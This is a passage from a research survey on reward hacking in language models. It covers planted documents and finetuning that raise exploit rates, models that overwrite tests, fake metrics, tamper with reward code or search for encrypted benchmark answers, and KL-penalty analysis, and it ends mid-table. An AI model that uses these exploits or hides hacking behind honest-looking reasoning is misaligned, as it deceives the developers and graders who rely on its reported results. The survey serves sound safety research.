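Documents about a Claude that hacks roughly doubled the rate, and documents about a Claude that doesn't reduced it by about a quarter. But the first set didn't raise the rate in one of the medium-sized models, and the second didn't lower it in the smallest, which struggled to give coherent answers. Exaggerating in a phone review is also very different from rewriting a test.

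A separate experiment measured test rewriting in versions of Haiku that had also had a short stage of reinforcement learning for answer format alone. The prompt gave every version the same information, including the grading code and comments explaining its weakness. The version trained on documents about a hacking Claude tried to overwrite the test in 0.09% of cases, against 0.02% for the version without documents and 0.01% for the version trained on documents about an honest Claude. Only the version trained on documents about a hacking Claude succeeded, in 0.03% of cases.

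Reinforcement learning can amplify successes even at these low rates. In the earlier example of a run with 51,200 rollouts, a success rate of 0.03% would give about 15 rewarded exploits before any learning.

Ordinary post-training removed most of the effect. After realistic training for helpful and harmless conversation, test overwriting fell to zero or to a rate that Hu and colleagues couldn't distinguish from zero. Milder hacking remained slightly more common, though some of those differences may be noise. The documents may still have had a lasting effect. In an extra experiment, the researchers trained the models on helpful conversations until all of them rarely reasoned about reward, then trained them in an environment whose grader accepted hacks. All the models began to hack more, whether or not they had been trained on the documents, but those trained on documents about Claude hacking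 reasoned about maximizing reward far more often than the rest.

### Approval can speed up hacking

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, went further and trained a model to approve of reward hacking. They generated about 56,000 documents set in a fictional world where reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws, so a well-behaved AI does it openly. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text.

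In the reinforcement learning that followed, Jose and Stastny gave the model 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so a correct program would fail. The prompt described two working exploits in every run, with or without the documents. Runs with the documents learned to hack faster and more reliably, and nearly all of them were hacking after 10 to 15 steps. Some runs without the documents did not learn to hack within the 24 steps. Among the runs that did learn, the hack rate reached about 100% with or without the documents.

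Jose and Stastny credit both the knowledge in the documents and their positive framing. The framing seems the better explanation. The prompt already told every model how to carry out the exploits, so the documents had little technique to add. Jose and Stastny also describe the documents as general-purpose, and suggest that documents about the specific exploits might have worked better for their main aim of stopping hacking from leading to wider misbehaviour. A third set of documents, with the same information but a disapproving tone, would separate the two explanations, but Jose and Stastny didn't run that comparison.

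The set-up also favoured hacking from the beginning, because correct programs failed the tests and only exploits could pass. A change in the model's inclination to hack might matter less on problems that it can solve honestly.

### Able when asked

EleutherAI's experiment most clearly separates a model's ability to hack from its inclination to do so. After reinforcement learning produced little hacking in its Qwen 3 models, EleutherAI finetuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 other types. It ran each test twice, once asking the model to look for exploits and once without asking.

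| Model after finetuning | Exploits used when asked | Exploits used when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | About 35% | Under 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | About 35% | About 25% |

The two models were equally good at finding exploits they hadn't seen in training when asked to, so a test of ability alone would have given them the same score. Without being asked, one kept exploiting most of what it could, while the other nearly stopped.

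Finetuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when told to look. In a few cases, it seems to have added new abilities. Both models had some success with one type of exploit, replacing part of the program's functionality with a fake, but only after finetuning.

EleutherAI speculates that the same reluctance explains the slow results of its earlier reinforcement learning. The researchers had varied the training settings and the mixture of exploits, and had given the model feedback and a second attempt, but only asking for hacks in the prompt made a clear difference. They hadn't tested this explanation directly by running reinforcement learning on the finetuned models.

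In the puzzle experiment, however, Qwen3-8B ended up cheating heavily after seeing a few cheats. The results most likely differ because one trick solves every puzzle, while a trick that works on one of EleutherAI's problems often fails on the next. Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment suggests that such narrow exploits spread less easily.

Khalifa and colleagues produced a similar gap between ability and inclination with a prompt. While training two Qwen models with reinforcement learning, they added a sentence about the loophole to every prompt, and both models used the loophole almost every time. When the researchers removed that sentence, hacking nearly disappeared. By then, the models had practised the exploit thousands of times, so they hadn't forgotten it. They had apparently learned to use it when a prompt mentions it.

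Training on the puzzle without such a prompt had a broader effect. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models ordinary programming exercises with up to three visible tests, and used a judge model to find solutions that just returned the expected answers. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of these cheats rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. On the puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B had learned to disable a check, not to memorize answers, so it probably carried over a general inclination to game tests. The evidence would be stronger if they had also tested a model trained on the puzzle without any cheats.

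### Why GPT-OSS looks different from study to study

GPT-OSS appears resistant to reward hacking in one set of experiments and unusually prone to it in another. Golechha and colleagues trained two GPT-OSS models, and neither learned to hack after reading about exploits. EleutherAI, however, found that GPT-OSS used new exploits about a quarter of the time without being asked. Both studies included the 20B model.

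The most obvious difference is that EleutherAI trained on demonstrations, which show a model what to do when given a problem, while the planted documents only describe what can be done. A model trained on the documents has to work out for itself how to apply them to a problem.

The prompts also differed. EleutherAI's problem descriptions contain hints disguised as specifications or error messages, while Golechha and colleagues gave no hints in the runs that failed. They also found that, before reinforcement learning, GPT-OSS trained on the documents hacked more often than the original model when the prompt described the exploits. The Olmo models generally showed no such increase. GPT-OSS may therefore have learned the documents' content but need a reminder in the prompt to recall it. This explanation fits both studies, but nobody has tested it.

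The comparison with Olmo is also confounded by training stage. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo models on the documents before any post-training, then gave them only a short course of instruction training. They had no such early version of GPT-OSS, so they started from OpenAI's released models, whose full post-training had presumably made their behavior harder to change. The result could reflect this difference in stage more than any difference between the two model families.

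The models' ability at the task may also have mattered. Golechha and colleagues report that when they switched to harder problems, hacking became more consistent, especially in the more capable models. If GPT-OSS solved more of the problems than Olmo did, a rare exploit would have faced more competition from honest solutions.

Finally, chance and training settings could account for some of the difference. All four GPT-OSS runs, two for each of two models, failed to produce hacking. If each run had an even chance of producing it, all four would fail about 6% of the time, so luck alone is an unlikely but possible explanation. Deng and colleagues also found that training settings alone can greatly change when hacking begins. A study that changes the model, prompts and training settings together can't show that one family of models is more prone to hacking than another.

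### What ordinary pretraining text contains

All these experiments deliberately add knowledge in concentrated form. The knowledge that matters for most models is what they have already picked up from ordinary text, and there is very little evidence about how much that is. None of these studies counted the descriptions of exploits in a real pretraining dataset or tested how a model's hacking depends on that number, and there doesn't appear to be a published measurement of either.

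The studies mostly infer what a model already knew from how it behaves. Khalifa and colleagues infer from the six models that didn't cheat at the puzzle that most public models have no strong tendency to hack by default. They also suggest that pretraining on code makes a model more likely to exploit tests. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B cheated without any finetuning, but Qwen2.5-Coder-3B didn't, so the pattern is weak. Jose and Stastny write that pretraining "presumably" links reward hacking with bad behaviour in general, and that the idea of reward hacking may be unusually well represented in pretraining data. Golechha and colleagues say that documents about reward hacking could easily end up in pretraining data, or may already be there.

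The closest available measurement is how often their models mentioned the three exploits before reading any planted documents. The rates ranged from 0% to 7%, so at least one model had probably learned something about the exploits from ordinary training. We can't infer much from these rates about where the knowledge came from or how much text it took.

The planted documents are also far more concentrated than they would be in ordinary pretraining data. The 70,000 documents total about 75 million tokens, which would be 0.0015% of a 5-trillion-token pretraining dataset, but these models read them undiluted near the end of training. Hu and colleagues say their own experiment also made the claims artificially prominent, because it generated so much text on one subject and saved it for the end of pretraining. They expect that more capable models might pick up such claims from an ordinary mixture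 of data, but they didn't test this.

Olmo 3 would be a good place to start, because its training data and intermediate versions are public. Researchers could search the data for descriptions of particular exploits and measure how often successive versions of the model mention those exploits and how often they use them without being asked. A stronger test would remove the descriptions from the data and repeat the pretraining, but for a large model this would cost far more than any of the experiments so far.

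## Exploits a model works out for itself

Demonstrations and planted documents teach a model exploits before reinforcement learning starts, but a capable model may find exploits without them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes an agent, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that had to build a small prediction model in five steps and report how well it worked. The agent opened the script that checked submissions. The script looked for three performance figures and a file containing the model, but never loaded the file. The agent made up plausible figures, saved an empty file and passed. In its written reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

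R1-Zero probably hadn't read about this particular script. It read the check and inferred what the check would miss.

### Recall or reasoning

R1-Zero certainly used prior knowledge, since it could read Python and knew roughly what figures such a model would produce. This is ordinary programming knowledge, and nobody could remove it without ruining R1-Zero. We can't tell from one instance of cheating whether it also drew on something narrower, such as forum posts about getting empty files past careless checks.

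An experiment to separate exploits a model works out from those it learned in pretraining would need two graders and two models. One grader would be pytest, a standard Python testing tool whose weaknesses programmers have discussed for years. The researchers would invent the other, write its documentation, and give it a flaw that a careful reader could work out. One model would learn from ordinary pretraining text, and the other from the same text with any descriptions of cheating on tests removed.

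If removing those descriptions reduced cheating only on pytest, the first model had probably been recalling known exploits. If it made no difference on either grader, general ability would be enough to find the exploits. If it reduced cheating on the invented grader too, reading about exploits teaches something broader, perhaps just to ask what a grader fails to check. The researchers would have to run every test both with and without a request to look for flaws, as EleutherAI did, to separate the ability to cheat from the inclination.

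No published experiment seems to have this design, but an easy partial substitute is to give a model more room to reason, which leaves its weights and any exploits stored in them unchanged. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tried this in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, using eight settings that allow cheating. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. All six models they compared exploited the settings more often at high reasoning effort than at low, although the error bars overlapped for three of them.

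Reasoning on the spot therefore seems to contribute a little. The two Claude models don't fit this pattern neatly, since their exploit rates were at least as high with no reasoning as with any amount of it. The researchers also chose exploits that are easy to carry out, to compare weak and strong models. Extra reasoning would probably matter more for an exploit that is hard to find.

### Reward tampering in 2024

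In *Sycophancy to subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test of whether a model would extend its cheating to a new kind of exploit. They trained the model on a curriculum of tasks that it could game in progressively worse ways. The first task rewarded it for echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. The researchers never trained it on the final task, in which it had access to a version of its own code and could edit the part that set its reward.

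The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the tampering in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful, without the curriculum, never attempted it in 100,000 trials. With 95% confidence, that model's true rate was below three in 100,000, so the curriculum raised the rate at least about 45-fold. In a run of 51,200 rollouts, the first model's rate would give about 70 cases of tampering before training had reinforced any of them, compared with one or two at most for the second model.

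The curriculum rewarded cheating but never rewarded editing the reward code, so it probably changed the model's inclination more than its knowledge. In support of this, the model tampered much less after the researchers trained away its sycophancy, though still more than the model not trained on the curriculum. Adding training for harmlessness made no significant difference.

Tampering was very rare, even with the curriculum and a set-up that encouraged it. The researchers told the model that it was in training and gave it a scratchpad presented as private. They did not claim that models in everyday use at the time would behave this way.

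*Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) repeated the five tasks without changing any weights. After each attempt, the model saw its reward, reflected on how to do better and tried again in the same context. In one example chosen for illustration, GPT-4o mini found a new way to game a task after a single reflection. A model can therefore acquire an exploit during an attempt without having planned one at the start.

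### What models have done since

By June 2025, models no longer needed a special curriculum to learn to cheat. METR, an organisation that evaluates the most advanced models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which includes a test of whether instructions help prevent cheating. Rogero reproduces the results.

| Instruction added to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
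| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The results will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The percentages are all multiples of five, which would fit 20 attempts per prompt. With samples that small, even the gap between 70% and 95% could be chance. But the high rates are hard to explain as a misunderstanding, since most attempts cheated even when the prompt ruled it out. The comparison also starts from a task that the model hacked 80% of the time, so it doesn't measure how often models cheat in general.

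Instructions worked better when Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the specific exploit available in each setting. The rate of cheating fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely cheated to begin with, and it fell almost to zero in the sales setting. They point out that a developer who doesn't know the exploit can't write such an instruction. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested five models on scenarios adapted from METR and from Palisade Research, another evaluator. OpenAI's o3 hacked by far the most, often after being told not to.

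Several 2026 cases that Rogero collects involve more elaborate inference. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, searched the internet for the encrypted answers and tried to decode them. Anthropic documented two successes and sixteen failures. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. The benchmark case combines recall with reasoning, since a model has to know that public benchmarks exist before it can guess that it is taking one.

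### Shortcuts on a small grid

Cheating by frontier models is hard to explain because outsiders can't see how the developers trained them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) uses a much simpler setting, AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine tiny games from 2017 adapted so that language models could play them as text. Several of the games have a visible proxy reward and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. The prompt showed the grid and the available moves but no goal or scoring rule.

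Four large models played without any training on the games. In one game, Absent Supervisor, the short route to the goal crosses a tile the agent should avoid, but the visible reward penalises this only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score, and the other three models showed similar gaps.

This is weak evidence that the models worked out an exploit, although Çağatan and Zhao call it specification gaming. All four models preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was there, and a model exploiting the supervisor's absence should have behaved differently when the supervisor was present. The prompt mentioned no rule about the tile, so the models may just have been heading for the goal. In a game about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well and appeared safe by accident, because it mistook the shutdown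 tile for an object to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, all four did badly on both the visible reward and the hidden score, and showed no gap between the two. In Boat Race, a grid version of the racing-boat problem, all four learned to step back and forth over one arrow tile instead of going round the track. The 7B and 14B models reached a visible reward of about 22 while their hidden score stayed near zero.

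Çağatan and Zhao blame the models' initial competence. A model that can already read a grid heads for the nearest reward, training reinforces the move, and the model stops trying anything else before it has sampled a full lap. Its prior ability therefore helps it find a shortcut and keeps it from finding the intended solution. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but didn't prevent it. Showing the model more of its own history or comparing individual steps didn't help either.

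For Boat Race, though, the scores suggest a simpler explanation. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without training and earned a visible reward of 24, barely more than the trained models earned by stepping back and forth. Even if the trained models had sampled a full lap, the visible reward would have favored it only slightly.

### What a model learns about its tests

The gridworld models were already capable enough to find a shortcut almost at once. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied what a model learns about its grader during training. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with a test suite open to essentially the same three exploits as in Golechha and colleagues' planted documents. In one, a program returns an object that compares as equal to anything. The model saw only the problem statements, and its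 reward was the share of tests passed.

The researchers tracked three abilities that they together call PRIME, after the initials of the paper's title. The model has to judge whether a solution solves the problem, predict whether it will pass the flawed tests, and explain how a wrong solution could pass them. At intervals during training, the researchers showed the model the same set of solutions and tested each ability separately. Two other language models graded its answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of successful cheats in that set for which the model scored at least 4 on all three abilities.

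| Training step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 | Judging correctness passed its threshold |
| 47 | Predicting the tests' verdict passed its threshold |
| 103 | Explaining the exploit passed its threshold |
| 124 | The combined PRIME score passed 0.35 |
| 164 | Sustained hacking began, at 25% of rollouts or more in two evaluations running |

The combined score therefore rose about 40 steps before sustained hacking. It also gave information about later hacking that the current hack rate did not. Versions of the model that hacked less than 5% of the time but had high PRIME scores were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 25% for versions that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had low scores.

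The length of the lead depends on where the researchers set the two thresholds, although they report the same order for nearby thresholds. A more serious problem is that the score came before *sustained* hacking, not before the first hack. In an example from the same run, the model was already using the object that equals anything at step 40, and its reasoning treated this as a proper solution. By step 140 it wrote that the answer was wrong but that the tests would accept it, so in this example at least, the model stumbled on the exploit before it understood it.

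The first ability is also less impressive than it sounds. The graders had no access to test results and gave high marks for a clear and specific judgement of whether a solution was correct, so a confident mistake could score well. At step 40, after this ability had passed its threshold, the model still defended 82% of a fixed set of cheats as correct solutions.

Further experiments show that the model had learned more than a fixed trick. Beigi and colleagues copied the model at about step 180 and trained the copies further under different rewards. When they closed two of the three loopholes, hacking moved to the one still open, and 60 steps later, 49% to 61% of rollouts exploited it. The model became better at explaining the remaining exploit 12 to 17 steps before it began using that exploit more.

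In another copy, they switched to the complete test suite, which rewards only real solutions. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, and later to 3%, but the PRIME score hardly changed. When they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A developer who saw only the model at 3% might have mistaken it for an honest starting policy.

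So optimization produces part of what the optimizer knows. What a model learns in one run becomes prior knowledge in the next, even if it shows no sign of hacking in between. Deng and colleagues reach a compatible view from their predictions of when hacking begins. They treat hacking as something that develops during training, not as a fixed property of the starting policy.

Beigi and colleagues provided neither planted documents nor hints, but a 7B OLMo model, from the same family as the ones Golechha and colleagues used, still ended up hacking in 45% to 50% of its rollouts. This is close to the no-documents comparison missing from Golechha and colleagues' study, and it suggests that an OLMo model may not need the documents to learn these exploits. However, the two studies used different problems and rewards, and giving credit for passing some of the tests may have made the exploits easier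 to find in Beigi and colleagues' experiment.

### Models that track their grader

A model may be able to predict what its grader will accept without the prediction affecting its behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how much behaviour depends on beliefs about what the grader will accept, a dependence they call reward-seeking.

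One experiment trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents to give them opposite beliefs. One copy was taught that the grader rewards a certain feature, such as a compact way of writing loops in Python, while the company's leadership wants the opposite, and the other copy was taught the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies use the feature shows whose preference the model follows. The documents contrast the grader with leadership because a model told only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too. The beliefs came from training rather than a prompt because a capable model may suspect a test if the prompt describes the grader's preferences.

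The method was applied to versions of o3 saved during a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish without the tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
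| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so it wasn't simply less honest. On coding style, it also became more likely during training to side with the grader over users or leadership, while its preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The results come from a single training run, and the researchers stress that the findings apply only to the kinds of task they tested.

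Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives the example of a model that always skips difficult tests out of habit, without considering what its grader rewards. A reward-seeker with a good grader may behave well. But a reward-seeker doesn't need to know an exploit in advance, because once it learns how a particular grader works, from a document or a stray file, it already has a reason to use that information.

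Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) produced a much more extreme case at Anthropic, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. It seemed aligned when a test had no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving.

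Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. It probably already knew a good deal about computer security, so the training seems to have changed its inclinations more than its knowledge. But long training on real tasks presumably also made the model more capable, and comparing it before and after can't separate the two effects.

### A threshold of ability, or more practice at cheating?

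Models may begin to work out exploits once they become capable enough. In the experiments by Beigi and colleagues, a 1.5B model finished training with a hack rate of 8% and a PRIME score of 0.10. The 7B model reached 48% and 0.62, and the 14B model reached 65% and 0.78. The jump resembles the sudden shifts that Pan and colleagues saw in control networks of increasing size.

But three sizes are too few to locate a threshold, and any threshold must depend on the exploit. The 1.5B model in Çağatan and Zhao's experiments easily learned to step back and forth over a tile. Comparisons of finished models are also inconsistent. Rogero cites a report that found more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models, and a benchmark that found the same, except for Claude models. *SpecBench* found less hacking in more capable models.

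The other explanation is that newer models have had more training on tasks they could game. Thaman's benchmark gives the clearest comparison, between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, which share their architecture and pretraining. V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples, while R1-Zero's was reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%, although their success rates were close, at 78% and 81%. Such a small difference in ability is unlikely to explain the gap in exploits. But V3's examples may have discouraged exploits, which would account for some of the gap.

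Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of exploits rose in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The rate rose by 301% when averaged over the coding settings and by 43% when averaged over the others. These models had trained largely on maths and code, so the larger rise in coding is roughly what one would expect if they had practised gaming similar tasks. But the models also became more capable, and some of the earlier ones couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat at all. The researchers say they can't tell how much of the increase comes from exploits that training rewarded and how much from the style of reasoning it teaches.

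Someone could test this by training two copies of a model on the same tasks for the same length of time, with exploits available to only one copy, and then giving both copies new tasks that can be exploited. If only the copy trained with exploits available cheated, practice would be the better explanation.

For now, training history seems to explain more of the difference in exploit use between recent models than ability does. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved similar shares of Thaman's standard tasks (88.5% and 87.9%), but Claude used no exploits, while o3 used them in 11.8% of runs.

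Ability still matters, partly because it affects how much a model needs to cheat. Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks with the same exploits available, where an honest solution typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models. It reached 19.6% for o3 and went from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, though that change is too small to be sure of for one model. A more capable model can find more exploits, but it needs them less on any given task. That advantage shrinks as developers give their better models harder work.

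## Penalties for moving away from the starting policy

Reinforcement learning can make a rare exploit common, so developers often penalize the policy for changing. They keep a frozen copy of the starting policy, measure how far the trained policy has moved from it, and subtract a multiple of that distance from the reward. They hope that a policy that stays close to a well-behaved model can't behave very badly. But the penalty for using an exploit depends on how likely the starting policy was to use it.

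The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀ is the starting policy and π the trained one, then

KL = the average of ln(π(*y*) ÷ π₀(*y*)) over the answers *y* that π gives

An answer that π gives a thousand times as often as π₀ did adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9, each time it appears.

### The price of an exploit

Training with the penalty tries to maximise the average reward minus β × KL, where the coefficient β sets how strict the penalty is. At the best possible policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise this total, so *r*(*y*) − β ln(π(*y*) ÷ π₀(*y*)) must be the same for every answer, where *r*(*y*) is the answer's reward. Rearranging gives

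π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β) ÷ *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, give the same solution for training on human preferences. *GARDO* (2025), a paper about reward hacking in diffusion models, uses it to compare two outputs. The ratio of their probabilities is the starting ratio multiplied by e^(difference in reward ÷ β).

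Suppose an exploit gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0. With β = 0.1, the odds of the exploit rise by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. The table shows the exploit's final probability for three values of β.

| Starting probability of the exploit | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |

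A policy that always uses an exploit incurs a penalty of β × ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability that the starting policy uses that exploit. With β = 0.1, the penalty for the rarest exploit in the table is 1.38, which is more than the reward gained from using it. The penalties for the other two are 0.92 and 0.46, which are less than the reward gained.

Keeping the exploit's probability below 1% requires a β of at least 0.11 if that probability starts at one in a million, and at least 0.22 if it starts at one in 10,000. The penalty applies equally to correct solutions, so a β of 0.22 would also keep a correct solution that starts at one in 10,000 below 1%.

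### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that only the exploit earns a reward. The exploit gains much less if honest solutions earn it too. Suppose the model solves a puzzle honestly in 20% of attempts and uses the exploit in one of every 10,000. With β = 0.1, the exploit ends at 0.05% instead of 69%, because every passing answer gets the same multiplier and there are still 2,000 honest solutions for each exploit. If the honest solutions earn only 0.8 because they fail a few tests, the ratio shifts towards the exploit by a factor of e², or about 7.

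The calculation has to be done separately for each puzzle. If the model solves half the puzzles 20% of the time and never solves the rest, its overall hack rate ends near 34%, and nearly all the hacks occur on the puzzles it can't solve. A real network shares its parameters across puzzles, so hacking on those puzzles may spread to the others.

The formula describes an optimum that a training run may never reach, because the run must first sample the exploit. The penalty is most effective against rare exploits, which the run would probably not have sampled anyway.

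*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) mentions set-ups that regularly replace the reference policy with the current policy, which helps training catch up with unpenalised runs. Each replacement also removes the penalty for earlier changes. With β = 0.1, if training reached the optimum, the reference was reset to that policy once, and training then reached the new optimum, an exploit with a starting probability of one in a million would end at 99.8%.

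### Why β means different things in different runs

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group, which weakens the penalty. Vojnovic and Yun point out that the effective coefficient is β multiplied by that standard deviation. For pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, and it is about 0.1 when 1% of attempts pass. A β of 0.1 then works like 0.01 in the formula above. The penalty is therefore weaker on hard tasks, where few honest solutions earn reward and an exploit has little to compete with.

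*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* analyses GRPO with this normalisation and an exact KL penalty. Training still multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so the ratio of cheats to honest solutions stays at its starting value, and an answer with zero starting probability stays at zero.

However, popular implementations of GRPO don't apply an exact KL penalty. They usually add an estimate of KL to the training loss, and Shah and colleagues show that this doesn't follow the gradient of the KL divergence between whole answers. According to Vojnovic and Yun, the penalty behaves like a divergence with the two policies swapped, which averages ln(π₀(*y*) ÷ π(*y*)) over the answers that the *starting* policy gives. It therefore penalizes the model for abandoning its old answers but hardly penalizes it for adopting an answer that the starting policy rarely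 gave.

They calculate that, with two possible answers and very large groups, the answer with the higher reward ends with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²) from any starting probability above zero. With β = 0.1 the minimum is 99%, so an exploit that starts at one in a million would end at 99% instead of 2%, if the run ever sampled it.

Shah and colleagues compared this version with one that subtracts a simple KL estimate from the reward and does follow the intended gradient. On Qwen2.5-7B with β = 0.05, the second version scored about 6% better in relative terms on maths problems like those in training, and 19% better on science questions. They measured accuracy, not hacking, so whether the correct gradient also restrains exploits better is still unknown.

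### A sweep over β

Golechha and colleagues varied β in the runs where the prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. They tried 0, 0.005 and 0.02 on all four models, and went up to 0.1 on the 32B Olmo model with several styles of hint. The models learned to hack at most settings. The 32B model learned to hack faster and more consistently when β was lower.

This loosely fits the calculation. The penalty compares the two policies on the same prompt, so if a hint makes the exploit more likely under the starting policy, it also reduces the trained policy's penalty for using it. But their β is not on the scale of the worked example, so the table's value for 0.1 can't be used to predict their results. They trained with the TRL library. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives a GRPO loss that applies the penalty token by token, alongside normalised advantages, whereas the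 example subtracts a penalty for the whole answer from its raw reward.

The sweep also leaves out the case that matters most for prior knowledge, where the models had only read planted documents. Golechha and colleagues set β to zero in all of those runs. Since the Olmo models rarely used the exploits before reinforcement learning, a penalty might have kept them from using the exploits more during training.

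A penalty meant to prevent hacking might also make it harder for a monitor to notice. In two runs of the 7B Olmo model that differed only in β, the hack rates were similar, but the model trained with β = 0.02 more often hacked while its written reasoning described an honest attempt. This may be because the reasoning is much longer than the exploit, so most of the penalty falls on changes to the reasoning. Golechha and colleagues don't claim a causal effect from two runs.

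Developers sometimes use little or no penalty. Hugging Face lists a penalty coefficient (β) of 0.001 for reproducing DeepSeek-R1's training, and zero for a later variant of GRPO. *Tulu 3* had already reported reward hacking on automatically checked instructions when the penalty was low.

### From learned rewards to a reference policy

The penalty became popular when rewards came mostly from models trained on human preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), Gao's team built a "real" reward and a simpler proxy that closely agreed with it on the starting policy's behaviour. They then optimised the proxy and used KL to measure how far they had optimised it. The real reward rose and then fell, roughly along an upside-down parabola.

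Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy makes enormous errors often enough (a *heavy-tailed* distribution). A policy can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying close to the starting policy and doing no better at the task. The reward models they tested seemed to have lighter tails. A test suite that returns 0 or 1 can't make enormous errors, so its weakness is the more ordinary one in the table, an exploit that was too common at the start.

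Later work tried to build the caution into the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) finetuned a reward model so that it would not overrate unfamiliar answers. Policies trained against this model didn't need a KL penalty, though policies trained against the ordinary reward model did much better with one.

Laidlaw and colleagues instead define reward hacking relative to the reference policy. They call a reward a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the traffic simulator, for example, high speed correlates with short journeys while cars drive roughly as people do. The correlation breaks down when cars block the slip road, which human drivers hardly ever do.

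The definition leads to a guarantee. Let *c* be the correlation and measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − *c*²) × χ²)) ÷ *c*

The chi-squared divergence χ² compares how often the trained policy and the reference policy visit each state-action pair. It is the ratio of the first frequency to the second, averaged over the trained policy's behaviour, minus one. The bound guarantees that the true reward improves if the proxy improves by more than a penalty, which grows with this divergence and is larger when the correlation between the two rewards is weaker. The bound applies only if the reference policy at least occasionally does everything the trained policy does.

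### Why χ², and why visited states

KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies, while χ² grows with the ratio itself. If a policy always uses an exploit that had a starting probability of one in a million, KL is 13.8 and the square root of χ² is 1,000. If the starting probability was one in 100, they are 4.6 and about 10. Suppose the penalty in the earlier example without honest solutions is 0.1 times the square root of χ². The best policy then leaves any exploit that starts below about 1% at its starting probability, and always uses any exploit that starts above that. So χ² penalizes rare exploits far more than KL does, but it doesn't protect against an exploit that is already common.

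Laidlaw and colleagues also prefer to compare the states that policies visit rather than their actions, because small changes in action can add up. In the diabetes simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes nearly the same actions as the reference policy, but the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single answer, but they can differ for an agent that uses tools over many steps.

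The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL over actions | χ² over visited states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
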